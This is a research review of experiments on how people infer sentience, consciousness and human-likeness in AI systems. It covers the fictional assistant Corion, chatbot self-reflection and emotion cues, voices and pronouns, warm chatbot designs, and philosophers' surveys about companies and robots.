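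Everyone then read the same story about Corion's day at work. The morning went well, but in the afternoon the boss blamed Corion for a mistake and made it work overtime while its colleagues stopped. Participants rated Corion's autonomy and sentience on scales from 0 to 100, and each score was the average of ratings for six capacities. The sentience capacities included feeling pain and perceiving with the senses.

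People who read the autonomous version rated Corion's autonomy at 75 on average, compared with 12 in the other group, which mainly shows that they had read the facts. Their sentience ratings were also about 30 points higher (95% confidence interval 24 to 36), although neither version mentioned feelings. This is a very large effect (d = 1.30). If the answers follow a bell curve, the average reader of the autonomous version rated Corion's sentience higher than about 90% of the other group did.

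Experiment 2 tested the reverse inference, from sentience to autonomy, with 256 new participants. In the sentient version, Corion had "unlimited sensing capacities" and a wide range of moods, and felt intense pleasure at the cool breeze. In the non-sentient version, it had no senses or emotions and didn't notice the breeze. Participants rated its sentience at 69 in the sentient version and 6 in the non-sentient version. Those who read the sentient version also rated its autonomy about 37 points higher than those who read the other version (d = 1.64).

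### Why would people infer feelings from independence?

The researchers' pilot studies, with 374 participants in total, suggest one reason. When asked which capacities make up sentience, people focused on feelings such as pain, pleasure and moods, but also included free will, self-awareness and human-like intelligence. They also considered free will part of autonomy. For someone who uses the words this way, learning that Corion chooses its own goals is evidence that it has part of what they mean by "sentient".

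The tendency extends beyond AI. In *Reasoning about sentience and animacy*, Weisman, Markman and Dweck (2015) studied how children and adults use emotion, autonomy or perception to infer the others in things they can't see. According to Pauketat and colleagues, people who learned that an unseen thing had emotions or could perceive also judged that it could do things such as move around independently. Pauketat and colleagues cite other research in which people attributed more sentience to a robot dog that seemed autonomous and to shapes that moved around a screen as if pursuing a goal.

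But the same paper also cites earlier work in which perceiving an AI as autonomous made people attribute more competence to it and less capacity for pain and pleasure, so a very independent machine can seem cold. Corion used its autonomy to satisfy its curiosity about the weather, and whether autonomy suggests feeling may depend on how a system uses it.

A system that turns on when a breeze cools the room, as in that example, has presumably detected the change in temperature, and perceiving with the senses was one of the six items on the sentience scale. Some of the 30-point difference may therefore reflect a sensible inference that Corion has something like a thermometer. Ratings on the six items tended to rise and fall together, so sensing alone is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the average doesn't show how much higher the ratings for pain were.

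The same problem affects Experiment 2 in the other direction. Something that can't perceive the world could hardly act independently in it, so readers of the non-sentient version had a logical reason to rate Corion's autonomy low, whatever they thought about emotions.

### Raising one rating or lowering the other

In Experiments 1 and 2, the comparison group read that Corion lacked the capacity in question, and no group read a neutral description. Reading that Corion is autonomous, for example, may have raised sentience ratings, and reading that it isn't may have lowered them, but the experiments can't separate the two effects.

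How much each list contributed to the 30-point difference depends on how people would have rated Corion without either list. In Colombatto and colleagues' follow-up study, ChatGPT averaged 12 out of 100 for mental states related to experience. If people would also have rated a neutral Corion at 12, denying its autonomy could have lowered the rating by at most 12 points, and the autonomous version would have raised it by at least 18.

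But in the AIMS survey, people rated AIs in general at about 37 on average for having feelings. If that is the baseline, the denial could account for the entire difference, and the autonomous version might have had no effect. ChatGPT seems the closer comparison, because Corion is also an assistant that answers questions and summarises information. The story about unfair overtime could have made even a neutral Corion seem more capable of feeling, though. A third group that read only Corion's job description and the story would have shown how much each version changed the ratings.

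### What if people also know whether it has feelings?

In Experiments 3 and 4, Pauketat and colleagues told every participant about both capacities, describing Corion as autonomous and sentient, only autonomous, only sentient, or neither. Experiment 3 had 741 participants. Experiment 4 had 1,451 and left out the labels "autonomy" and "sentience", in case these had influenced the answers.

The autonomous version still raised sentience ratings in both experiments, but by far less. The researchers report this as a partial eta squared of 0.02, which means that autonomy accounted for about 2% of the variation in sentience ratings that the other parts of the design left unexplained. To compare this with Experiment 1, one can convert it into an approximate d. With four groups of similar size,

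d ≈ 2 × √(F / df),

where F is the test statistic and df is slightly less than the number of participants. For Experiment 3, this gives 2 × √(12.00 / 737) ≈ 0.26.

| Experiment | Participants | Effect of autonomy on perceived sentience (d) | Effect of sentience on perceived autonomy (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: only autonomy described | 254 | 1.30 | – |
| 2: only sentience described | 256 | – | 1.64 |
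| 3: both described | 741 | about 0.26 | about 0.45 |
| 4: both described, no labels | 1,451 | about 0.24 | about 0.43 |

If answers varied about as much as in the earlier experiments, a d of 0.25 is 5 or 6 points on the 100-point scale, down from 30. The most natural explanation is that people guess whether Corion has feelings from how autonomously it acts when they have no other information, but mostly go by what they are told when they have been told. Autonomy had about the same small effect whether Corion was described as sentient or not, so a plain denial of feelings seems to have prevented most of the inference from autonomy to feelings.

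Another possible explanation is that participants who had just read that Corion has no moods or emotions were repeating this without believing it applies to any real system. Timing may also have played a part, because Experiment 3 took place after ChatGPT's release, in what Pauketat and colleagues describe as a different media climate. But the two descriptions had very large effects on the capacities they mentioned, so people were still responding to what they read. The change in design is a more likely reason for the smaller effect than the change in climate.

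Autonomy still had a bigger effect on a separate measure of mind perception, which included both "having feelings" and "thinking analytically" (d was roughly 0.8 in Experiment 3 and 0.7 in Experiment 4). Since autonomy hardly affected sentience ratings in these experiments, most of the rise probably came from the items about thinking. So people who knew whether Corion had feelings seem to have treated its independence mainly as a sign of intelligence.

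The researchers also asked about AI in general, where the effects were much smaller. Reading about an autonomous Corion made people see AI as slightly more harmful in all three experiments that varied autonomy (d = 0.28 in Experiment 1). Reading about a sentient Corion did so only in Experiment 2 (d = 0.32), where the text left open whether it was autonomous. Perhaps those participants assumed that a Corion with feelings would also act on its own, and that worried them. Exploratory analyses of Experiment 4 are consistent with that explanation. Both descriptions tended to slightly increase agreement that AIs deserve decent treatment, but neither consistently changed support for banning advanced AI.

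A meta-analysis of all 42 effects in the four experiments gave an average d of 0.90 for describing sentience and 0.70 for describing autonomy. These averages support the claim that describing sentience has more influence overall. They don't show how much any particular belief will change, because they combine effects of about 3 on perceptions of the capacity the text described with effects near zero on views about policy.

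### Why Corion changed ratings more than the companion video did

In Experiment 1, describing Corion as autonomous shifted sentience ratings by about 30% of the scale, while the companion video shifted emotional ratings by about 9%. The gap is smaller in standardized effect sizes (d = 1.30 versus roughly 0.65), partly because answers about Corion varied more from person to person. The experiments differ in several ways that could explain the gap.

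The two studies' results may differ partly because of their comparison groups. Chen and colleagues compared the companion video with two other videos and with no video, and neither of the other videos said that language models lack emotions. Pauketat and colleagues compared opposite extremes. Chen and colleagues might have found a larger difference if their machine video had said that language models have no intentions and can't understand anything.

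Participants also had only the text to go on when judging Corion. Most of Chen and colleagues' participants had used ChatGPT, and the instructions asked them to take their experience into account. ChatGPT's very low ratings in Ladak and colleagues' survey suggest that many people already doubt that real systems feel anything, which makes it harder for a video to change their minds. The Corion texts were also more extreme, with phrases such as "completely independently" and "unlimited". The companion video mixed its claims about caring with ordinary information about training data and clarifying questions.

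The biggest difference may be in what the answers express, because someone who rates Corion's capacity for pain is judging a character in a short text. The text states that Corion has intense emotions, so a high rating seems to be the only correct answer. Even so, the average was 69, not 100, and the ratings varied widely (standard deviation 26), so some participants seem to have resisted the premise or had trouble imagining it.

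People are much more reluctant to see an AI as conscious when its description leaves them room to disagree. In *Public Skepticism about AI Consciousness*, a series of five experiments with 3,455 participants, people imagined future AI systems that looked and behaved just like humans, and on average still thought the systems had very little consciousness. Those participants were given strong hints that the systems might be conscious, while people who read about Corion were told as fact that it had feelings. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) notes that the same person may see a mind in an AI in one context and deny it in another. Someone who gives Corion a high rating therefore may not give one to the chatbot on their phone.

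This objection applies less to the inference from autonomy to sentience, because the autonomous version contained no statement about feelings for participants to repeat. They had to add the feelings themselves, even if they were only filling in the details of a story. People may do the same with real systems they know little about.

### New facts and new words

These experiments can't show that mental wording misleads people, because they change what the AI is described as doing as well as the wording. If two news stories describe the same event, but one says an assistant "selects the next task on its list" and the other says it "decides what to do next", any difference in what readers believe comes from the wording. But a story in which the assistant abandons its work to read about the wind describes a different event from one in which it sits switched off. Readers should judge a system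 differently when they learn that it does different things. They might still be wrong to infer that it has feelings, but the wording wouldn't have caused the mistake.

The Corion texts also used mentalistic wording, since the autonomous Corion "decided" to change its goal. The same event could have been described as a temperature sensor switching Corion on and the program then moving to another task. An experiment could combine each set of facts with each style of wording to measure their effects separately. Neither Pauketat and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues did this.

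Still, the Corion results suggest a way in which wording could matter indirectly. If readers take "decides" to mean that a system acts on its own initiative, they may go on to infer that it feels something. In Experiment 1, the autonomous version raised perceived autonomy by 63 points and perceived sentience by 30, or roughly half a point of sentience for each point of autonomy. If a few mental verbs raised perceived autonomy by 5 points, and the relationship is proportional, perceived sentience would rise by

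5 × 30 / 63 ≈ 2.4 points.

An effect of that size would be hard to detect in most of the experiments so far. For readers who also know whether the system has feelings, the same calculation with Experiment 3's results gives less than half a point. Both figures are guesses about how Corion's readers would respond to a much weaker description. Experiment 1 also probably overstates the link, because of the temperature example and because it had no neutral group.

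The inference from independence to feeling may matter more when the description is accurate. Companies now sell agents that browse the web and carry out tasks with little supervision, and it is accurate to say that these agents act without waiting for instructions. If people make this inference, belief in AI sentience could grow as systems become more autonomous, even if journalists avoided words like "wants" and "decides".

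## Do a chatbot's own words and interface make it seem conscious?

The people who rated Corion had only a written description to judge it by. Someone who uses a real chatbot can also judge it by how it behaves. It calls itself "I" and says it is glad to help. It may have a name and a voice, and it may claim or deny having feelings.

Chatbots seem more conscious to some people when they reflect on themselves or express emotions of their own. But when an AI told participants that it was suffering, most didn't believe it. Names, voices and a warm manner make chatbots seem more human-like, which is different from seeming conscious. In a large experiment in six countries that measured both, a more human-like design had no significant effect on how conscious the chatbot seemed.

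### Self-reflection, emotion and knowledge

*Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* provides the most direct evidence on which remarks make a chatbot seem conscious. The researchers held 39 conversations with Claude 3 Opus, a chatbot from 2024, and selected 99 passages from its replies. Three of the researchers scored each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features, such as knowledge, fluency and empathy. Then 123 South Korean adults, who knew an AI had written the passages, read a short explanation of subjective consciousness and rated how conscious the AI seemed in each passage, also from 1 to 5.

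Because everyone rated all 99 passages, the researchers could fit a separate equation to each person's ratings:

rating = b₀ + b₁ × self-reflection + b₂ × emotion + … + b₈ × knowledge

Each coefficient from b₁ to b₈ shows how much that person's rating tended to change when a passage scored one point higher on one feature and the same on the other seven. If b₁ is positive, the person tended to give higher ratings to passages in which the AI reflected on itself.

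The eight features significantly predicted the ratings of 82 of the 123 people. Self-reflection mattered for 39 people and the AI's expression of its own emotions for 35, and both generally raised ratings. Knowledge also mattered for 39 people but generally lowered ratings, perhaps because a passage full of facts reminds people of an encyclopaedia.

Self-reflection had a detectable effect on only about a third of the participants, and emotional expression on slightly fewer. Weaker effects on other participants could have gone undetected, since each equation relied on only 99 ratings.

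The researchers distinguished emotion from empathy. "That sounds exhausting" shows understanding of the user's feelings, while "I felt sad when I read that" reports a feeling of the chatbot's own. Participants did not rate passages with more empathy as more or less conscious overall. The distinction is useful because companies can build a sympathetic chatbot without having it claim any emotions.

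The same feature could also have opposite effects on different people. The researchers looked at which features affected each of the 82 people's ratings and found seven groups. Fluent language lowered the ratings of one group and raised those of another. Other groups responded mainly to self-reflection, emotion, unexpected replies or the expression of a distinct point of view. Kang and Kim later checked the grouping by leaving out one person at a time, and 79 of the 82 stayed in the same group. The groups therefore seem fairly stable within this sample, but at about 12 people each on average, they are too small to show that the wider public divides into the same seven types.

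A more serious limitation of the study is that the researchers didn't take one passage and vary a single feature. A passage in which Claude wonders about its own existence differs from one about Roman history in topic as well as self-reflection, and the equations adjust only for the eight features. The scoring of those features is also hard to assess. According to the paper, the three researchers reached a consensus whenever their scores differed by more than 4 points, which can't happen on a scale from 1 to 5.

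### Does "I might be wrong" have the same effect?

*Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a remark that makes an AI seem more conscious, apparently when summarising the Korean results. The Korean researchers defined self-reflection as recognising oneself as a distinct entity, reflecting on one's internal states and gaining insight from them. "I might be wrong" needn't involve any of this. It can simply express uncertainty, and people don't think a weather forecast has an inner life because it includes a margin of error.

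The results also only partly fit the same paper's "gate effect", in which signs of thinking lead people to infer experience. Self-reflection raised the ratings, as the theory predicts, but fluency had mixed effects, knowledge lowered the ratings, and logical reasoning was not among the main influences. If the effect is real, a chatbot's talk about itself seems to trigger it more reliably than signs of intelligence do.

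### An AI that says it can suffer

A chatbot can also claim to have feelings. In the *Reluctance to Harm AI* game, where people could "harm" a chatbot for money, the researchers instructed GPT-4 to act as though it were sentient. Participants' average rating of its capacity to suffer rose only from 9.5 to 15.1, on a scale where 100 meant a capacity comparable to a human's. Caviola reports that participants tended to think the AI was pretending to have feelings.

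This scepticism is reasonable, because people learn something from a statement only if it is more likely when true than when false. In symbols, what matters is the ratio

P(AI says it suffers | it can suffer) / P(AI says it suffers | it can't suffer).

If the instructions make the AI plead for mercy in either case, the ratio is 1 and the pleading is no evidence. Caviola describes a similar argument by the philosopher Jonathan Birch, known as the gaming problem. Crying out is good evidence of pain in an animal, but much weaker evidence in a system that has learned to imitate how humans express pain. Caviola expects experts to be more alert to this than laypeople, who may rely on what they can easily observe. But laypeople in this game seem to have discounted the pleading too.

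The 5.6-point rise is also hard to attribute to the claim alone. The same people answered the same question before and after a whole conversation, so other parts of the conversation or the repeated question could have contributed.

The pleading may have influenced behaviour more than belief. In *Moral Concern for AI*, the later version of the study, participants became less willing to harm the AI as the game went on. Women and older participants were more reluctant to harm it.

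Caviola cautions that the game was brief and artificial. Participants could see that the AI begged whenever they chose the option labelled as harm, which made the begging look staged. A companion chatbot that mentions feeling lonely after months of friendly conversation might be more persuasive.

### How both results can be true

The two studies' results are compatible. An AI's expressions of emotion made it seem more conscious in the Korean study, which compared passages with each other. If someone rates most passages 1 and the emotional ones 2, the equations will detect the effect of emotion, even though this person never thinks that the AI is probably conscious. In the game, an AI describing its own agony persuaded hardly anyone, but the capacity to suffer that people attributed to it overall also rose slightly, from a very low level.

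A rise in the average can also come from large changes in a minority. If a third of the players had raised their ratings by 17 points and nobody else had changed theirs, the average would have risen by about 5.6 points, as it did. We can't tell from the published averages whether this happened, but the Korean results make it plausible, because self-reflection and emotion each affected only about a third of the participants.

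The two groups also answered different questions. One rated how conscious an AI seemed in a passage, which is partly a judgement about the writing, much as a reader can find a character in a novel convincing. The other rated an AI's capacity to suffer, which is more clearly a judgement about the system.

The Korean participants were not especially sceptical, however, as 46% rated the likelihood that AI could have subjective consciousness at 4 or 5 out of 5. They gave this rating after reading 99 passages, many of which may have been chosen because they showed features linked to consciousness, and this could have raised their answers. Differences between countries could also explain part of the gap, so the two studies can't show that implicit cues work better than explicit claims. Testing that would require showing comparable groups the same conversation with either a claim to have feelings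 or a less direct expression of emotion.

### When a chatbot denies having feelings

Most chatbots don't claim to be sentient, and Caviola notes that ChatGPT denies having feelings or desires when asked. Kang and Kim point out that these standardised denials may reflect what companies have trained the models to say. If a chatbot would deny having feelings whether or not it had any, its denial is no more informative than the pleading in the game. Users who know this have to rely on other evidence, but others may take the denial at face value.

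A denial can also contain the kind of remark that made Claude seem more conscious. Suppose a chatbot replies, "When I examine my own responses, I find no sign that I feel anything." The reply denies feeling but presents the chatbot as a distinct entity that can look inward, which is close to how the Korean researchers defined self-reflection. A flat statement such as "This program has no feelings" avoids that implication. An experiment would have to test whether the difference in wording affects people, and the effect may vary from person to person, as it did with fluency.

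In the Corion experiments, telling participants that the assistant had no emotions seems to have largely kept them from inferring feelings from its autonomy. But that statement was part of the researchers' description of a fictional product. People have less reason to doubt such a description than a chatbot's claims about itself, because the chatbot's manufacturer has an interest in what it says.

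### "I" and a spoken voice

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested two of the simplest cues, the word "I" and a voice. Each of the 2,165 US participants asked a simulated chatbot 20 prepared questions on subjects such as cooking, travel and medication. The chatbot introduced its answers with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". Some participants only read the answers, while others also heard them in a computer-generated female voice. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of the four combinations and kept the answers identical.

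Participants then rated the system on authenticity, humanism, awareness, realism and competence. Adding up the five ratings gave a score out of 25. People who heard the voice gave slightly higher scores, and from the published test statistic one can estimate the effect size:

d ≈ 2 × 3.85 / √2161 ≈ 0.17.

This is a small effect. Using "I" had no detectable effect on the score.

Of the five ratings, "awareness" is the closest to consciousness, but the total also includes qualities such as competence. The total could therefore be higher because the voice sounded realistic, even if no one thought the system was more aware.

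The voice also made people rate the answers as more accurate, although the text was the same. The voice had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the system overall. When the system said "I", people rated its answers about medication as more accurate but its answers about careers as less accurate.

Pronouns could still matter despite the result for "I". The experiment changed only the short phrase that introduced each answer, and most people already expect chatbots to say "I". A system that says "I remember our last conversation" makes a much bigger claim about itself with the same pronoun.

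*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, tested the same two cues with 1,530 US adults aged 18 to 78. Google Research describes what appears to be the same study and reports that the voice raised human-likeness ratings and perceived accuracy to a similar degree in every generation. Again, "I" had no effect.

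### What chatbots do over several turns

Participants in Cohn and colleagues' experiment couldn't ask a follow-up question. Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) studied conversations in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. They listed 14 human-like behaviours, including claims to have a body or a personal history, expressions of inner states, and attempts to build a relationship with the user. A language model then played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots from 2024.

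All four chatbots behaved similarly. They used first-person pronouns and validated the user's feelings or views in more than half of their messages. But nine of the 14 human-like behaviours first appeared after the opening reply in at least half of the conversations where they occurred. A chatbot that had just behaved in a human-like way was also more likely to do so again. An experiment that shows people a single answer could therefore miss much of what they would see in ordinary use.

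Relationship-building, such as showing empathy, was the most common behaviour. The Korean results suggest this does less to make a chatbot seem conscious than talking about its own emotions does. Ibrahim and colleagues think companies may train chatbots to be friendly but to avoid claims such as having had a childhood. If so, companies may have reduced one of the stronger cues that make a chatbot seem conscious while keeping a weaker one.

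The researchers instructed one version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to show the 14 behaviours often and another to show them rarely, then had 1,101 adults each chat with one version for 10 to 20 minutes. Participants rated the first version as more human-like, at 4.00 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 for the second. A randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second about 71% of the time, counting ties as half. If the ratings are normally distributed, this corresponds to a d of about 0.76, much larger than the effect of adding a voice.

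Participants also described the chatbot in their own words, and the researchers scored the descriptions with AnthroScore, the program that compares the probabilities of human and non-human pronouns. The two groups' scores barely differed, even though people had rated one version of the chatbot as more human-like. A randomly chosen person from the first group scored higher than one from the second about 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

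The instructions changed many behaviours at once, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The main result is the average score on four questions from a scale for judging how human-like a robot seems. By itself, that average doesn't show whether participants thought the chatbot was more conscious.

### Names and a warm manner in six countries

An experiment by Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, separates the two judgements. The researchers recruited 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States to talk to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, in their own language. They told everyone that they were talking to an AI, and varied two aspects of it:

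- **Design.** One version had a human icon, a name such as Alex, an informal tone, and replies that varied in speed and length. The other had a robot icon and a consistent, neutral delivery.
- **Sociability.** One version was warm and empathetic, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other was factual and focused on the task.

Compared with the plainest version, human-like design alone raised ratings of how human-like the chatbot seemed by 0.20 points on a five-point scale, and sociability alone raised them by 0.18. Together they raised ratings by 0.39, so the two effects seem to add up. No version tested a name or an icon on its own, so the experiment can't show whether calling a chatbot Alex makes a difference by itself.

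The changes significantly affected seven of the ten qualities that participants rated, but not intelligence, competence or consciousness. They could still have had a small effect on ratings of consciousness. For human-likeness, the margin of error was about 0.14 points either way. If the margin was similar for consciousness, the true effect of the most human-like version was probably less than 0.3 points.

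Consciousness ratings may already have been too high to rise much, but that is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In an earlier study by the same team, 1,100 people in ten countries talked to GPT-4o for about four minutes, and 75% then rated it 4 or 5 out of 5 for being conscious. Nearly as many, 68%, gave it a 4 or 5 for being human-like, yet those ratings still rose in the later experiment.

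The 75% is far higher than the roughly one in ten Americans in the AIMS survey who said that ChatGPT was sentient, even though this chatbot was instructed not to pretend to be human or attribute human characteristics to itself. The way the question was asked probably explains much of the difference. People rated the chatbot just after it had answered them, and "conscious" appeared alongside qualities such as intelligence and empathy, so they may have read the word more loosely. In Spanish and Portuguese, for example, "consciente" also means "aware". The sample was also much more international, and people in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Mexico and Nigeria generally found the chatbot more human-like than people in Germany, Japan, South Korea and the United States did.

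When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32% of participants mentioned how the conversation flowed, 23% mentioned its speed, and fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. This suggests that people can judge a chatbot human-like without thinking about whether it has experiences. The result doesn't contradict the 75%, since the question was about seeming human.

### Which studies measured consciousness

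*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) reports on more than 2,000 interactions. A chatbot's warmth and its apparent understanding of the user predicted how human-like people found it, but its competence did not. All three predicted trust. In the Korean study, empathy had no overall effect on perceived consciousness. A sympathetic reply may therefore make a chatbot seem more like a person without making it seem more conscious, though the two studies differ in many other ways.

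The table shows what people rated in each study.

| Cue | Study | What people rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reflection and the AI's own emotions | *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* | Consciousness | Each affected about a third of participants, generally raising ratings |
| Claims to be suffering | *Reluctance to Harm AI* | Capacity to suffer | Rose from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100 |
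| "I" in place of "the system" | Cohn and colleagues | Human-likeness (including awareness) and trust | No effect on human-likeness |
| A spoken voice | Cohn and colleagues | Human-likeness (including awareness) and trust | Slightly more human-like (d ≈ 0.17); answers seemed more accurate |
| Fourteen human-like behaviours | Ibrahim and colleagues | Human-likeness | 4.00 against 3.25 out of 5 |
| Name, icon, informal tone and warmth | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Human-likeness and consciousness, among others | Human-likeness up 0.39 points; no significant effect on consciousness |

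Trust is a third judgement, and it doesn't always increase with human-likeness either. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found that human-like design could increase trust in one country and reduce it in another.

### Four weeks of conversation

Using chatbots often might lead people to see them as more conscious. In the Korean study, people who used chatbots more rated AI consciousness as more likely (a correlation of 0.31), as did those who knew more about language models (0.34). Colombatto and Fleming found a similar link between use and perceived consciousness in the United States. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference in human-likeness ratings between heavier and lighter users. None of these comparisons can show whether use changes beliefs.

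*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested longer use with 2,028 UK adults, who talked to an AI for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions, ranging from a cold, formal one to a warm one that encouraged a relationship. The warmer versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own.

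To create the versions, the researchers trained a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents relationship-seeking in the model's internal activity. They then added a multiple of it while the model was producing text:

new activity = original activity + λ × steering vector.

A λ of 1 gives the warmest version, 0 leaves the model unchanged, and −1 gives the coldest. The researchers can adjust the behaviour in small steps, and users can't easily override it by asking the chatbot to act differently.

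People who talked to the relationship-seeking versions felt more understood by the AI than those who talked to the colder ones, by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. This measure included feeling connected to the AI and feeling that it was aware of their thoughts and feelings, so it comes fairly close to measuring mind perception. These users also felt about 6 points sadder when conversations ended. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects on attachment.

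In their abstract, Kirk and colleagues also write that people's beliefs about AI consciousness in general had changed after four weeks, but they don't say how much or in which direction. Ratings of feeling understood fell by 1.7 points a week across all versions, and faster for the warmer ones. Sadness at the end of conversations grew over the same period, mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access. People can evidently become more attached to a chatbot while feeling less understood by it, so attachment alone isn't good evidence that they see more of a mind in it.

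Chatbots are moving toward the warmer end of this range. Kirk and colleagues tested 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking rose by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. The typical 2025 model behaved as their experimental model would at a λ of about 0.28, so many people who use an ordinary chatbot every day already encounter a mild form of the behavior the experiment tested.

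## Do people hear functional claims about AI as claims about feeling?

A researcher who writes that a language model has "functional fear" is making a functional claim, which describes how some state affects the model's answers. Readers may understand this and not change their view of whether the model has feelings, or they may conclude that the model is frightened.

The best evidence comes from experimental philosophy, in which philosophers survey ordinary people about concepts such as belief and pain. Most of the experiments predate modern chatbots and are about companies and simple robots. They suggest that people can accept that something knows, wants or sees without concluding that it can suffer. But people seem to make this distinction less reliably when they know little about the thing they're judging, and it's unclear how they understand words for emotions.

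### Companies that intend but don't feel

A company plans and makes decisions, but hardly anyone thinks it can be in pain. In 2008, the philosophers Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz used this to test whether people separate thinking from feeling. Participants read ten sentences about an invented firm, Acme Corp., and rated each from 1 ("sounds weird") to 7 ("sounds natural"). Sytsma and Machery, in *How to study Folk Intuitions about Phenomenal Consciousness*, a critique of this work, give the averages:

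| What the sentence said about Acme | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Intends to release a new product | 6.6 |
| Wants to change its corporate image | 6.3 |
| Knows that it can never compete with a rival | 6.1 |
| Has just decided to adopt a marketing plan | 5.2 |
| Is now experiencing great joy | 4.7 |
| Is getting depressed | 3.7 |
| Is feeling excruciating pain | 2.7 |

Knobe and Prinz concluded that ordinary people have a concept of phenomenal consciousness but don't apply it to groups. If so, someone could accept that a chatbot "wants to help" in the way they accept that a company like Acme wants a new image, without thinking it feels anything.

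Sytsma and Machery offer another explanation. People may reject the sentence about joy because a company can't do what joyful beings do, such as smile, laugh or wag a tail. To show that people notice such limits, they had students rate sentences about Acme's behaviour. "Acme Corporation is building a new factory" averaged 6.7, and "Acme Corporation is eating a burrito with hot sauce" averaged 1.2. This difference was about as large as the gap between ratings for intending and feeling.

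The dispute matters for chatbots because, unlike a company, a chatbot can joke, complain, apologise and say it is in despair. If people deny joy to Acme because they don't think a company is the kind of thing that has experiences, they may deny it to a chatbot too. If they deny it only because Acme doesn't act joyful, they have less reason to deny it to a chatbot that does.

### Does the word "feeling" make the difference?

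In another study, Knobe and Prinz compared emotion words with and without "feeling". "Acme Corp. is upset about the court's recent ruling" averaged 5.3, but "Acme Corp. is feeling upset" averaged 1.9. They found a similar gap for regret (6.1 against 2.8). They took this to mean that people are willing to say a company is upset, but not that it feels upset.

However, only the sentence without "feeling" mentioned what Acme was upset about. When Sytsma and Machery moved that phrase to the sentence with "feeling", the gap reversed. "Feeling upset about the court's recent ruling" averaged 3.9, while "is upset" averaged 3.0. This comparison has the same flaw in reverse, because the two sentences still differ in both the phrase and the word "feeling".

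The two studies do, however, cover all four combinations between them:

| "Acme is upset" | Without "feeling" | With "feeling" |
|---|---|---|
| No reason given | 3.0 (Sytsma and Machery) | 1.9 (Knobe and Prinz) |
| "About the court's recent ruling" | 5.3 (Knobe and Prinz) | 3.9 (Sytsma and Machery) |

Averaging over the two rows gives the effect of adding "feeling":

[(3.0 − 1.9) + (5.3 − 3.9)] / 2 = 1.25 points lower.

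If one group of participants simply rated everything higher, that difference would cancel out, because each study supplies one number on each side. By the same method, adding a reason raised the ratings by about 2.2 points. The figures for regret are similar, at 1.3 points for "feeling" and 2.0 for the reason, but they are harder to trust because "Acme Corporation regrets" is barely a sentence. So the added phrase probably explains much of the original result, but perhaps not all of it.

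This is a rough calculation across two samples, and a cleaner test found no effect. Sytsma and Machery had 48 students read a text that defined depression as a drop in activity that gives time to reflect on mistakes, and described Acme Corporation as being in that state. Some students rated the sentence "Acme Corporation is depressed" (4.1 on average), and others rated "Acme Corporation is feeling depressed" (4.0). With so few students, the true difference could be as much as a point. But the result doesn't support the idea that the word "feeling" is enough to make people read a sentence as being about experience.

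Philosophers treat "the model feels afraid" as a claim about experience, but not "the model is in a state of fear". Ordinary readers may hear both as claims about experience, which is a problem for researchers who expect them to notice the difference.

### Robots that believe, and may or may not hurt

Robots resemble chatbots more than companies do, because a robot is a single thing that acts. In 2010, the philosopher Bryce Huebner published two experiments about a character, David, who had either a human or a robot body and either a human brain or a computer processor. According to the psychology blog Mind Hacks (*Intuitions about phenomenal consciousness*, 2008), participants learned that the robot acted exactly like a human. They then said how much they agreed that David feels pain and that he believes 2 + 2 = 4.

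Agreement about the belief did not differ significantly between the four versions, but agreement about pain was significantly higher for the ordinary human than for each of the others. Giving a human a processor reduced agreement about pain even though his body was still human, whereas Mind Hacks reported that the key factor was how human the body seemed, not what people thought about the "machinery". In the second experiment, which asked about an emotion instead of pain, both versions with a processor scored significantly below the ordinary human.

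Huebner took this to show that people attribute beliefs based on what a system does, but apply stricter criteria to pain and emotion. The evidence for that contrast is weaker than it looks, because each version had only about 22 to 28 readers. There was also no significant difference when the study directly tested whether David's construction mattered more for pain than for belief (p = 0.13), or more for the emotion than for belief (p = 0.16). A significant effect for pain but not for belief doesn't show that people judge the two by different criteria.

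Participants disagreed about whether part-human, part-machine beings felt pain. Of the 23 who judged a robot with a human brain, nine agreed that it felt pain, seven disagreed and seven did neither. Of the 25 who judged a human with a processor, 11 agreed and eight disagreed. These beings behaved just like people, so many participants were apparently willing to infer pain from behaviour.

### The robot that sees red

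Justin Sytsma and Edouard Machery then ran a study with a much simpler robot. Philosophers usually put seeing red and feeling pain in the same category, because it feels like something to do either. If ordinary people think the same way, they should attribute both to a robot or neither.

The robot, Jimmy, has a video camera, wheels and two grasping arms. In a later version of the story, researchers put Jimmy in a room with a blue, a red and a green box and tell it to put the blue one in front of the door. Jimmy does this without difficulty. Other participants read the same story about Timmy, a normal undergraduate. In the original study, participants answered questions such as "Did Jimmy see red?" on a seven-point scale.

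In *Two Conceptions of Subjective Experience* (Sytsma and Machery, 2009), people without training in philosophy tended to say that a robot named Jimmy saw red but did not feel pain. Sytsma and Machery conclude that philosophers and ordinary people think about experience in markedly different ways. They suggest that ordinary people judge by valence, meaning whether a state is pleasant or unpleasant. Pain is unpleasant, while seeing red is neither.

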